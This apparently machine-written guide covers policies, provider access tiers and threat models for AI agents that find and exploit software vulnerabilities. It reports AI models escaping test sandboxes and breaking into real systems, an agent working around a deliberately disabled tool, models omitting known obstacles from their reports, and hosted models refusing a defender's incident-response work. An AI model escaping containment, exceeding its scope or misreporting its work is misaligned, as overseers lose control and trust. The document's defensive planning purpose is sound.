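# Acceptable use policies, threat models and pre-deployment testing for AI tools that find and exploit software vulnerabilities

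## What these tools do and what an organisation must decide before using one

Almost all software contains mistakes, and some let a person do something they should not be able to do, such as read another customer's records or take over the machine. Such a mistake is called a vulnerability. An exploit is the code or sequence of steps that uses a vulnerability, and a zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about, so no fix exists. Finding zero-days in well-tested software and writing exploits for them used to be slow work for a few experts. Since April 2026, AI systems have done both with little human help, and these systems have reached company security teams, security vendors and government cyber agencies.

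Most of these systems are agents, meaning AI models connected to tools, such as a command line, that work through many steps by themselves. An organisation that runs one on its own software may learn about weaknesses before an attacker does, but it also lets a program that writes working attacks run on its own machines. Organisations wrote their existing rules and checks for automated scanners and human testers, both of which behave differently from agents.

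### From a guess to a confirmed flaw

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes step by step how its researchers hunt for vulnerabilities. They put the program under study and its source code in a container, an isolated computing environment with no route to the internet or to other systems. They then give the model a paragraph that amounts to a request to find a security vulnerability. The model reads the code, picks a spot where something might go wrong, and runs the program to check. It adds debugging code if the result is unclear, and repeats the process. Finally, it reports either that it found nothing or that it found a bug, in which case it supplies a demonstration exploit and the steps to reproduce it.

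For a large project, the researchers first have the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that handles logins or takes in raw data from the internet may get a 5. Many copies of the agent then search different files in parallel, so that they don't all find the same bug. Another copy reads each finished report and judges whether the bug is real and important enough to pursue. Human specialists check the most severe findings before Anthropic sends them to the software's maintainers. Checking reported flaws and ranking them for repair, known as triage, is slow enough that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities by the time the account appeared.

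Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that tried the same model, describes much the same loop. The agent writes code that ought to trigger the suspected bug, compiles it and runs it. If the program misbehaves as predicted, that proves the bug is real. Otherwise, the agent reads the failure, changes its hypothesis and tries again.

Running the program helps distinguish a real flaw from one that only sounds plausible, but it works better for some flaws than for others. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, where a program reads or writes data outside the space set aside for it, partly because a standard checking tool detects these as they happen. They sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found, and all were genuine. That result can't be assumed to hold for flaws in business logic, such as a refund that a customer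 can claim twice, because they produce no crash for a tool to detect.

The method also works with generally available models. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) used such models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on targets that included the Linux kernel, Windows drivers, device firmware and web applications. Their workflow has five phases: study the target, decide which parts and which kinds of flaw to focus on, propose specific vulnerabilities, verify them, and pass the confirmed ones on for repair or further analysis. They found that agents were much more effective when they followed this workflow than when they were asked for vulnerabilities in one go. An organisation whose rules cover only restricted models would therefore miss much of what its staff can already do.

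### What changes from a scanner or a hired tester

The two main kinds of conventional scanner are static analysis tools and fuzzers. Static analysis tools examine code without running it, either by tracing where outside data can flow or by matching the code against patterns of known flaws. They overestimate what a program might do, which produces false alarms that people spend time sorting out. Fuzzers run the program on many random inputs and watch for crashes. This scales well but leaves some paths through the code unexplored.

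Bajaj and colleagues describe a flaw in the core of Apple's operating systems that shows the gap between fuzzers and agents. A comment in the code said the program should reuse a block of memory if it was large enough, but the line below tested for the opposite. Anyone who read those few lines with the right question in mind would have spotted the error, yet it shipped in macOS in September 2023 and stayed until March 2026. A fuzzer would have needed a purpose-built set-up to reach it. An agent can compare the comment with the code because it interprets the meaning of both.

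Unlike scanners, agents improvise. Bajaj and colleagues describe an accidental experiment in which they told an agent to study a driver through an analysis program that was not running. A scanner would have stopped with an error, but the agent switched to another tool on the machine and still found problems. This was welcome in a laboratory, but it could be a problem if an agent works around a network connection that somebody closed on purpose.

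The closer comparison is with a penetration test, in which an organisation hires people to attack its systems and report how far they got. The tester and the client sign a document that sets the scope, meaning which systems may be tested and which actions are allowed. It usually also gives dates and an emergency telephone number. Much of the protection comes from the tester, who can stop and ask who owns an unfamiliar machine, and who faces legal and professional consequences for carrying on regardless. An AI agent signs no such document and receives its scope as text in its instructions, backed by whatever technical barriers the organisation has put up.

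Skill used to act as a barrier too, and it is getting lower. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious class of vulnerability overnight, Carlini and colleagues report, and had a complete, working exploit by morning. Money is not much of an obstacle: a thousand runs over OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost under $20,000 and turned up a crash bug 27 years old along with several dozen other findings. (The run that found the old bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be.)

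In at least one case, an agent succeeded only with expert help. Bajaj and colleagues watched it fail for two days to get past a defence in the Linux kernel, until a human specialist found a way around the defence and the agent finished the task. But they used an older model. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview obtained working exploits on Linux autonomously, so it would be rash for a policy to assume that an untrained employee cannot get far.

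### The parts of a set-up

A model by itself only produces text. The harness is the software around it that supplies tools, instructions, limits and checks. An organisation can change its harness even when it cannot change the model, and the same model can behave quite differently from one harness to another.

The sandbox is the isolated environment meant to contain the agent's actions, such as Anthropic's container. Egress means any path by which traffic can leave that environment. This includes an open web connection, but also a connection to a server that supplies software packages, which is easier to forget. The sandbox may make it possible for the agent to act outside its scope, which defines what it is permitted to do. In that case, only the agent's adherence to its instructions prevents it from doing so.

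Safeguards are the training, classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) and monitoring that an AI provider uses to limit harmful use of its model. Anthropic's current range shows how much they matter. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

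Safeguards of this sort mainly address customers who mean harm, and do not specify which machines a particular customer may test. Providers have also begun to work on keeping tools within authorised limits. OpenAI's launch post *GPT‑6 Cyber* (5 November 2026) presents a security model that the company trained to stay within the scope researchers set. Such training makes overstepping less likely, but an organisation still needs the sandbox in case it happens.

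### April to December 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers so that they could repair important software before comparable models became widely available. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a California Cybersecurity Integration Center bulletin for the state's public bodies, records that people outside this group soon gained access. Press reports in late April described three people who had got in through an outside vendor's environment, and Anthropic revoked their access.

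At that point the model still looked like an exception. New Zealand's cyber security agency, the NCSC, told senior leaders in its guidance of 23 April 2026, *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence*, that other leading models could also identify vulnerabilities, but that producing a working exploit with them was not an automated process. That difference disappeared before the end of the year.

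Access widened over the summer. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards, and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, to a small group of defenders. On 21 August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) introduced an intermediate form of access, in which business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code and receive the findings without using the model directly.

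According to disclosures in July and August, models in cybersecurity tests had reached real systems, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 1 September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after such disclosures. OpenAI, preparing to release its Astra model that month, said that only a group of testers would have access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions at first.

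OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, published on 17 November, states that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol both meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability, according to a passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A model meets this threshold if it can, without human intervention, find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, is better at finding vulnerabilities and less likely to escape sandboxes in controlled tests, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026). Even with this improvement, organisations still have reason to check the sandbox.

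Evidence from outside the companies supports this. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. In April the institute reported the first success by any model on a small, weakly defended network; the new network has stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the reservations: the institute had switched the cyber safeguards off, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. These are fair points about what a stranger could do with the public version, but they are less reassuring for a security team that has joined an access programme, a provider's scheme for giving vetted users models that refuse less security work, because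 that team is asking for a tool closer to the one the institute tested. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

### Three decisions

An organisation that wants to use such a tool must first decide what uses to permit and write them into an acceptable use policy. The policy states who may use the tool, for what purpose, on which targets and with whose approval. It is separate from the provider terms, the rules an AI company imposes on its customers, and can be stricter than them.

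One early choice is whether anyone needs to operate the model directly. Anthropic argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can steer a model, and that the risk is much lower when they receive only a specific output, such as a patch. Its scanning product follows that reasoning by returning a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes, and a person must approve every patch. That may well be enough for a review of source code. But a product that reads code cannot show whether an intruder could move from one machine on a network to the next, and an organisation that wants to know this will have to let an agent try it.

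The organisation must next decide which harms to plan for. A threat model is a structured account of what an organisation must protect, from whom or what, how harm could occur, and which controls apply. It should cover outsiders with similar tools, the organisation's own agent, and the agent's results. When maintainers have patched fewer than one in a hundred of the flaws an agent has found, the list of unpatched flaws is worth stealing. After the leak in April, the threat model should also include the vendor's systems, as the California Cybersecurity Integration Center pointed out to the state's agencies.

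Last, the organisation must decide what tests to require before internal deployment, which means making the tool available to its own staff or systems. It is easier to test whether the agent can find bugs than whether it stays in scope when a task is going badly, or whether the sandbox holds if the agent goes out of scope. The agent's own account of its work is weak evidence on either of these last two points, so a test needs logs that the agent cannot write to. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI found the GPT-6.2 models more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from reports of their work.

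An organisation's existing penetration-testing policy is a useful starting point because it already covers who approves a test and whom to call if a server goes down. However, it was written for a small number of accountable people working at human speed, and each of those assumptions needs to be replaced.

A hypothetical payments company has 800 employees and a small security team that wants to run a vulnerability-finding agent on the company's own source code. The team also wants to let the agent attack a copy of the company's network that has the same software and access rules as the live one but no customer data. The company has bought penetration tests from outside firms for years and has a policy for those, but nothing in writing about agents.

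## Terms that AI providers set for security work

The payments company's security team needs to know what the AI provider allows before the company writes its own rules. A tool that refuses halfway through a task is of little use, and breaching the provider's terms can end the company's access. A general usage policy binds every customer, and an access programme relaxes some safeguards for customers the provider has checked.

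### Authorisation

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans customers from discovering or exploiting vulnerabilities in a system without its owner's authorisation. The ban does not cover systems that the customer owns or operates, or work within the rules of a bug bounty, a scheme in which a company pays outsiders for the flaws they report. Anthropic added the policy's section on computer compromise in September 2025, citing new risks from more capable agents (Anthropic, 2025). The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks policy changes.

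Anthropic holds users responsible for whatever their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy, described in its help article on security access, covers work done with malicious intent, without authorisation or "in excess of granted authorization". Read literally, the OpenAI wording puts a customer in breach if its agent accesses a machine outside the authorised scope, even if staff did not intend it.

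Anthropic may respond to a suspected violation with a warning, a limit on use, a suspension or a permanent ban. It says that being blocked is not in itself a sign of a violation, which should reassure security teams whose ordinary work sets off the classifiers.

The payments company's own source code almost certainly includes open-source packages that other people maintain. The exception for systems a customer operates probably covers packages running inside the company's product, but the company would be wise to confirm that it does before an agent finds a zero-day in one.

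### OpenAI: from Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI's access programme began as Trusted Access for Cyber. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* described three levels of access. Everyone got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Vetted defenders got the same model with fewer refusals, for work such as triage, malware analysis and checking that patches work. A smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber, for penetration testing and for red teaming, in which staff play the attacker against their own organisation. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

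OpenAI illustrated the difference with a publicly known vulnerability. When a user asks for a working demonstration of it, the default model refuses and offers help with detection. The middle level writes the demonstration and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, but refuses to run it against a live target. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber agrees to do that. The prompt gives a web address without saying who owns it, although the result OpenAI displays comes from a local test server. The example shows that a model can tell little about authorisation from the request alone. OpenAI pairs GPT-5.5-Cyber with stronger verification and account controls, so the model is not the only check.

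OpenAI still barred vetted defenders from stealing credentials, hiding from detection, keeping a lasting foothold in a system, deploying malware and exploiting third parties' systems. From 1 June, it also required individuals using the most permissive models to turn on phishing-resistant login, which prevents a fake website from capturing and reusing login details. Organisations could instead attest that their own single sign-on system was phishing-resistant.

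By June the programme had become part of Daybreak, OpenAI's line of security products. OpenAI then told customers to reserve an organisation or workspace for it, separate from anything that served their own customers. By the end of November, Daybreak had two approved tiers, Blue and Red, above the standard one. OpenAI describes Blue as suitable for most security teams and lists triage, malware analysis and incident response among its uses. Red is for advanced assessments and vulnerability research, and is open only to businesses, apart from a few individual exceptions.

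What a user gets depends on the model and settings as well as the tier. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red. Every Red organisation may use the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber, the model OpenAI trained to stay in scope, requires a separate approval and a security set-up that OpenAI verifies. Approval takes effect only after an administrator enables access for particular staff or projects, and only for requests made with Daybreak on.

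Even Red leaves some safeguards in place. OpenAI's help article doesn't list them, so a team may discover one only when it blocks the team's work. The payments company could review its source code at the standard tier, but it would probably need Red for an agent to attack the copy of its network.

### Anthropic: Glasswing and the verification programme

Anthropic started with a much smaller group. Tolomia (2026) reported in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that Project Glasswing grew from about 50 partners in April to roughly 200 in June. New members had to meet Anthropic's security criteria. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

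Anthropic at first required the project's participants to keep their discoveries confidential, at the participants' request, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. While the project still had about 50 members, critics objected that only a few large companies would know about threats to everyone else. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about an urgent risk.

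Anthropic revised the agreements, and participants may now share findings with other firms' security teams, government agencies, industry bodies, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public if they follow responsible disclosure practices. This normally means telling the software's maker first and allowing time for a fix. The original rule sensibly aimed to keep unpatched flaws from attackers, but it also kept people running the same software from learning about them. A company that joins any access programme should read the clauses on findings as carefully as those on use.

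The Cyber Verification Program was for everyone outside Glasswing, and it had a single level until the autumn. The July version of Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divided risky requests into two groups. Anthropic blocked work with almost no defensive use, such as writing ransomware, for everybody. It also blocked dual-use work, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, but would lift that block for vetted customers.

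Anthropic replaced its single access level with three tiers in October. Its *Cyber Verification Program* lists incident response, malware analysis and vulnerability validation under Defense Access, which is open to individuals as well as organisations. Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit development for up to 75 users. Specialized Access covers offensive tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfer networks, for up to 25 users. Running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an applicant for Specialized Access. Anthropic reviews each application for that tier with the US government, but existing Glasswing members move into it without a new review for current models.

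Denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system until it stops working, remain banned at every tier, even for a company that wants to test its own systems. Mass destruction of data, extortion and any request with a stated malicious purpose are also banned at every tier.

The payments company's first plan is fairly easy to accommodate. Anthropic lets anyone use its generally available models to look for vulnerabilities in their own source code, but its classifiers may interrupt an agent that tries to prove a flaw by exploiting it. Defense Access is meant for that kind of work. Alternatively, if the company has an Enterprise plan, an administrator can turn on Claude Security, the scanning product that has used Mythos 5 since August. This does not give the company access to Mythos 5 anywhere else, so staff write fixes with whichever models the company already had.

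Its second plan, Red Team Access, is harder to qualify for. An in-house team that applies has to document the organisation's security programme, for example with a current security certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It must name the team and its leader, and show its competence through professional certifications, published work or a redacted test report. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

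The payments company has always hired outsiders for this work and may have no such team. In that case, Anthropic advises that the testing firm apply. The firm then needs a second approval to work for clients, who receive only finished results and never prompt the model themselves. The company could therefore end up buying a service instead of running an agent against its network itself.

Having a real security team does not guarantee admission to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. An earlier version of the document, from October, lists reasons for refusal, including the risk that a government could compel an organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

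### Google, Microsoft and a comparison

Google published no selection criteria when it announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber for governments and trusted partners on 21 July, as TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) pointed out. On 2 September it launched the Fairwind Program with a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, and more than 650 partners. According to Flynn's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026), Google gives priority for admission to national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms.

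Google checks an applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. Partners may give access only to their internal cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing staff. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* also requires them to track which employees use the model and how. Partners therefore do part of the record-keeping, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms focus on what the provider retains.

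Microsoft puts more controls on the product than on its users. Its model MAI-Cyber-1-Flash is available only inside MDASH, a Microsoft harness that finds, validates and helps fix flaws. Suleyman and Gallot (2026), in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*, list role-based permissions, audit features and sandboxes with no internet access as controls. Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* says the model is limited to "verified defenders" but doesn't explain how Microsoft verifies them. A Microsoft executive told Axios that the company still had to "earn the right" to give its security agents more autonomy (*Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers*, 2026).

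| Programme | Who is vetted | What is unlocked | What is logged | Who is responsible for authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak | Organisations; individuals for Blue only, with few exceptions | Fewer refusals, depending on tier and model; specialised models with Red | Misuse monitoring; approval brings no exemption from data retention | The customer |
| Anthropic Cyber Verification Program | Organisations; individuals for Defense Access only | Defensive work, then penetration testing, then tests of critical systems | Data retention and human review of safety flags, unless the customer has an exemption | The customer; Red Team applicants confirm advance approval of each test |
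| Google Fairwind Program | Organisations, with background checks | A specialised model; authorised attack simulation, reverse engineering and malware analysis | The partner must track employees' access and use | Simulations must be authorised; the programme description names nobody to check |
| Microsoft MDASH | "Verified defenders", by unstated criteria | A specialised model inside Microsoft's harness only | Audit features, with no public detail on what they record | Not stated in the product description |

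Logging creates a security risk for the customer. The prompts and results of a vulnerability hunt contain source code and details of unpatched flaws, so retaining them gives attackers a second place to steal this information. Anthropic allows some organisations to use its programme without retention, and is preparing an option that lets eligible customers keep the data in cloud storage they control. OpenAI handles exemptions from retention separately, and requires an extra safety-processing arrangement when a customer with an exemption uses GPT-6 Cyber.

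### What the provider checks

Customers would soon notice if some of these rules did not work. In Anthropic's developer console, a workspace stays inactive until it meets the security requirements. An organisation that exceeds its limit of Red Team or Specialized users loses programme access in every workspace until it is back under the limit. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber accepts requests only from approved IP addresses.

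Other terms depend on the customer's word. Applicants for Red Team Access attest that they run background checks, use devices the organisation controls and restrict outbound network traffic. Anthropic does ask for proof of identity and competence that it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually won't be enough. This proof helps to establish who the applicant is, but the published procedures of Anthropic and OpenAI do not include checking the document that authorises a particular test on a particular system.

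Published terms also don't show how often a provider enforces them, and none of the programme documents counts suspended accounts or withdrawn approvals. The best public evidence is indirect. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) described cases of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026 involving its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company evidently looks for abuse and finds some, but nobody can calculate its detection rate from these cases because the report cannot include the ones it missed.

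In June, the US government used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after it received reports of a way around Fable's restrictions on cyber tasks, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. A model that a provider has approved for a customer can therefore become unavailable for reasons outside the contract, even if the customer has done nothing wrong.

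Terms also change quickly. In one October version of its rules, Anthropic was not yet accepting applications from companies that wanted to build customer products on these models. In a later version, it opened applications for some defensive products. That version is dated 6 October but lists Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. A security team that relies on a clause should keep a dated copy.

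### The case for vetting, and two setbacks

A request for an exploit can read the same whether the sender wants to test a patch or break into a company. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, a research review (Siddik, 2026), treats this as a dual-use problem, because a filter may be unable to tell an incident responder from an attacker when both submit the same material. A filter that has only the text must help both or refuse both. Vetting adds information that the text lacks, which is OpenAI's argument for tying wider access to greater confidence in who is using a model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised.

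Vetting also gives providers time to prepare for a broader release. Microsoft's *From capability to responsibility* (2026) defends phased access, arguing that it lets trusted defenders evaluate a model's capabilities in constrained settings first. Anthropic gave a similar reason for Glasswing. In early June it was still declining to release Mythos-class models to the public because it lacked adequate safeguards, CyberScoop reported. Fable 5 came out with new safeguards on 9 June, so the wait was about two months for many defenders.

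The first setback came in April, when outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview. They came in through a vendor's environment, so checks on the approved partners were irrelevant. According to a bulletin from the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, Anthropic said it had revoked the access and had no other concerns about access control. The bulletin mentions no resulting attack.

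Today's requirements would make a repeat harder. From 15 December, even Defense Access will require phishing-resistant sign-in and ban long-lived API keys, the password-like strings that let a program use a model. These measures make a stolen or shared login less useful, but they offer less protection against someone at a vendor who already has a valid login. The case for vetting therefore depends on how good the controls are on everyone who can reach the model.

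In the second setback, the safeguards instead shut out a defender. In July, after OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, the company's responders needed to reconstruct the intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first sent the material to commercial models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the providers' safeguards blocked these requests, which were full of real attack commands. Fortune (2026) later reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable and that they had refused a large part of the work.

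The responders switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. They ran the model on their own machines, so neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company. Hugging Face advised other defenders to vet a capable model and have it ready to run on their own infrastructure before an incident.

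Hugging Face's disclosure states that the experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, but some people drew larger conclusions from it. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, told his followers that the episode proved there was no reason to limit American models on tasks Chinese models would do. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, whose business is built around open models, told Forlini that proprietary models are dangerous to rely on during an attack because they may flag the user's account or refuse to examine malicious code. Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools, and Platformer traced it to frustration over the refusals.

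Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, argued in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that no leading provider offered legitimate incident responders a verified way past the guardrails. This was slightly overstated, since OpenAI's programme had listed malware analysis since May and Anthropic's was accepting applications for dual-use work. But Anthropic's programme did not then cover Fable, and it aimed to decide on applications within two business days. The intrusion lasted about four days, including part of a weekend. Organisations that had applied earlier had a verified way past the guardrails, but one that applied after finding an intruder on a Saturday might not have been approved in time.

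OpenAI responded by bringing Hugging Face into Trusted Access, and its account of the incident encouraged other defenders to apply (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's October tiers put incident response and malware analysis under Defense Access, again with a two-day target for decisions. Both changes should help organisations that enrol before an incident, but neither fully solves the problem. Anthropic warns that approved users may still be blocked from permitted work, and OpenAI's Blue tier leaves the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra in place.

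Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, summarised the objection on the website of SANS, a security training organisation: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." He is right about emergencies. An exception process makes more sense for planned work, because the team has time to apply and the provider's monitoring may catch something that the company's own staff miss.

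The payments company should therefore apply for defensive access now and keep a self-hosted model ready for when access is refused. No provider will monitor how staff use the self-hosted model, so the company will have to decide who may start it, what data it may read and who reviews the logs.

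## Acceptable use policies that organisations write for themselves

When a company runs a model on its own machines, only its own policy and the law apply. When a provider hosts the model, the customer may also need the provider's approval to use it. In TechRadar's *The waitlist is not the control*, Nik Kale, an engineer who contributes to AI security standards, argues that customers should not treat this approval as most of the preparation they need. The approval determines who may use the model, but not whether the customer is ready to connect the model to its own source code, logs and list of unpatched flaws.

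Kale proposes an acceptance test in five parts, each ending in a decision on whether to connect the tool. The customer should be able to trace every route into the model's environment, including those open to the provider's support staff and contractors, and should know exactly what data leaves its own perimeter. The model should only observe and analyse unless a separate system approves anything more. The customer should be able to cut off access within a set time without losing the evidence, and one person should have the authority to do so without convening a committee.

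The part about access routes addresses something that has already happened, since outsiders reached Mythos Preview in April through a vendor's environment. This part may also be the hardest to pass. A large AI provider has little reason to give a payments company of 800 people a full account of its contractors, so the company would have to refuse the tool or accept a gap. The company has much more control over the other four parts and can write them into a policy.

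### What the cyber agencies advise

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *10 questions to ask when using AI models to find vulnerabilities* on 11 May 2026. According to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*, the agency advises organisations to decide first what they want to achieve and to consider whether something other than AI would achieve it better. It also says that an organisation with no process for ranking and fixing flaws can become less secure by finding more of them.

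The agency supports this with figures for 2025. More than 40,000 vulnerabilities received a CVE number, the public identifier for a known flaw. The US cyber agency CISA added about 400 to its catalogue of flaws that attackers have used, and about 40 were zero-days when attackers first used them. On those numbers, most organisations would gain more from installing existing patches than from hunting for zero-days. The figures cover only attacks that somebody noticed, and they predate Mythos Preview, so the share of zero-days may well grow. But the advice would still hold after a fairly large increase, because an organisation that can't install patches on time can't make much use of new findings.

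For organisations that go ahead, the NCSC recommends starting with systems that outsiders can reach and having both AI and people check the results. It also draws attention to the permissions an organisation gives the model, the provider's data retention, and the countries whose laws apply to a hosted model. Four days later, the NCSC's *Thinking carefully before adopting agentic AI* (2026) advised organisations to manage simpler uses before attempting more ambitious ones.

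*Frontier AI* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, recommends running the AI in a sandbox, ideally in a test or development environment, under a service account (a login for a program instead of a person) with only the permissions it needs. It also recommends fixing root causes and whole classes of flaw instead of one finding at a time, which seems sensible because the tool may find the same mistake in many places.

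Earlier advice from Switzerland and California is vaguer and would not help a security manager decide whether an agent may access a live server. *Use of AI in vulnerability management* (2026), which Switzerland's NCSC published on 1 May after a growing number of enquiries, recommends established measures, such as keeping systems up to date and controlling access, but contains no rules for using the tools. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center said such models could help review code and look for intrusions that earlier defences had missed, provided the work relied on governance, trained staff and established controls.

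Two documents on agents in general are more helpful there. Agencies from five countries issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026) in May. It treats an agent's permissions and tools as parts of the system, so approving a model by name approves only part of what will run. The UK NCSC published interim advice in August, after several incidents in which agents took unsanctioned actions. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the agency wants organisations to write down what an agent may and may not do before they deploy it, including "red lines" it must never cross. Organisations still have to work out how to apply this to an agent whose job is to write exploits.

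The guidance above is advice to other organisations, and security firms, banks and government agencies have published hardly any of the rules they apply to their own staff. They may have good reason, as a document that names systems, approvers and forbidden actions would interest an attacker. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes weekly sessions in which teams used AI to scan departments' public code, but it is not a policy that another organisation can copy. Because so few of these rules are public, outsiders can't compare two policies and see which one prevented an accident. There is no record of results to support any particular clause, so the case for it rests on agencies' advice, experience with penetration tests and reasoning.

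### Users and targets

Ordinary AI policies mainly cover what staff type into a chatbot and what they do with the answer. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, for instance, tells staff to keep sensitive information out of AI tools unless someone has approved it, to check results, and to learn how a tool stores data. A penetration-test agreement goes further by identifying the testers, or at least their firm.

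An agent makes it harder to decide who belongs on that list. *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* (Witts, 2026) reports that Paul Chichester, the UK NCSC's director of operations, said in June that the latest models were "democratizing" penetration testing within the UK government. This helps departments that could never get enough specialists, but it also means that some people who can start an attack won't know when to stop it. A policy should therefore name the operators individually and require training, while letting a much larger group of developers read the findings they have to fix.

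The agent also needs its own entry. The UK NCSC recommends giving every agent a unique identity, separate from human users' identities, and only the permissions its task requires. If an agent uses an engineer's login, it can access everything the engineer can, and the logs won't show which of them took each action.

Penetration-test agreements already list targets, usually by network address. That works for a tester who checks the list before trying a new machine. But an agent that starts from source code may find a supplier's server address in a configuration file and treat the server as its next target, so the policy has to cover systems that nobody thought to list.

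A company can most easily authorise testing of software it wrote and runs itself, although a cloud host may have its own conditions for attacks on machines it rents out. For a supplier's product, the company needs to check whether the licence allows this kind of analysis, and it needs the supplier's consent before an agent connects to the supplier's servers. Open-source licences generally allow anyone to study and run a copy of the software, but the project's website and build servers belong to someone else. A policy stating only that "open-source software is in scope" would not distinguish between the copy and those systems.

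The payments company's copied network may contain the live network's configuration files, including working passwords and the addresses of partner banks. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from four companies reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Staff therefore need to remove live credentials from the copy and block its routes to the outside before any test.

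### Legal authorisation

Under computer misuse law, permission to access a system has to come from whoever is entitled to control that access. An AI provider can't give a customer permission to access a third party's system, whatever tier the customer has reached. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer intending to gain access that one knows is unauthorised. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers intentional access without authorisation, and access that exceeds an authorisation.

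Both laws depend on what a person knew or intended, which makes them hard to apply to an agent. If an agent connects to another company's server, its operator may not have intended it to. It is unclear how a court would treat this, and a company would need legal advice in each country where it works. An operator who sees the connection in the logs and lets the run continue would probably be in a worse position, because they could not easily claim ignorance. The server's owner may also sue for any damage, whether or not anyone committed a crime.

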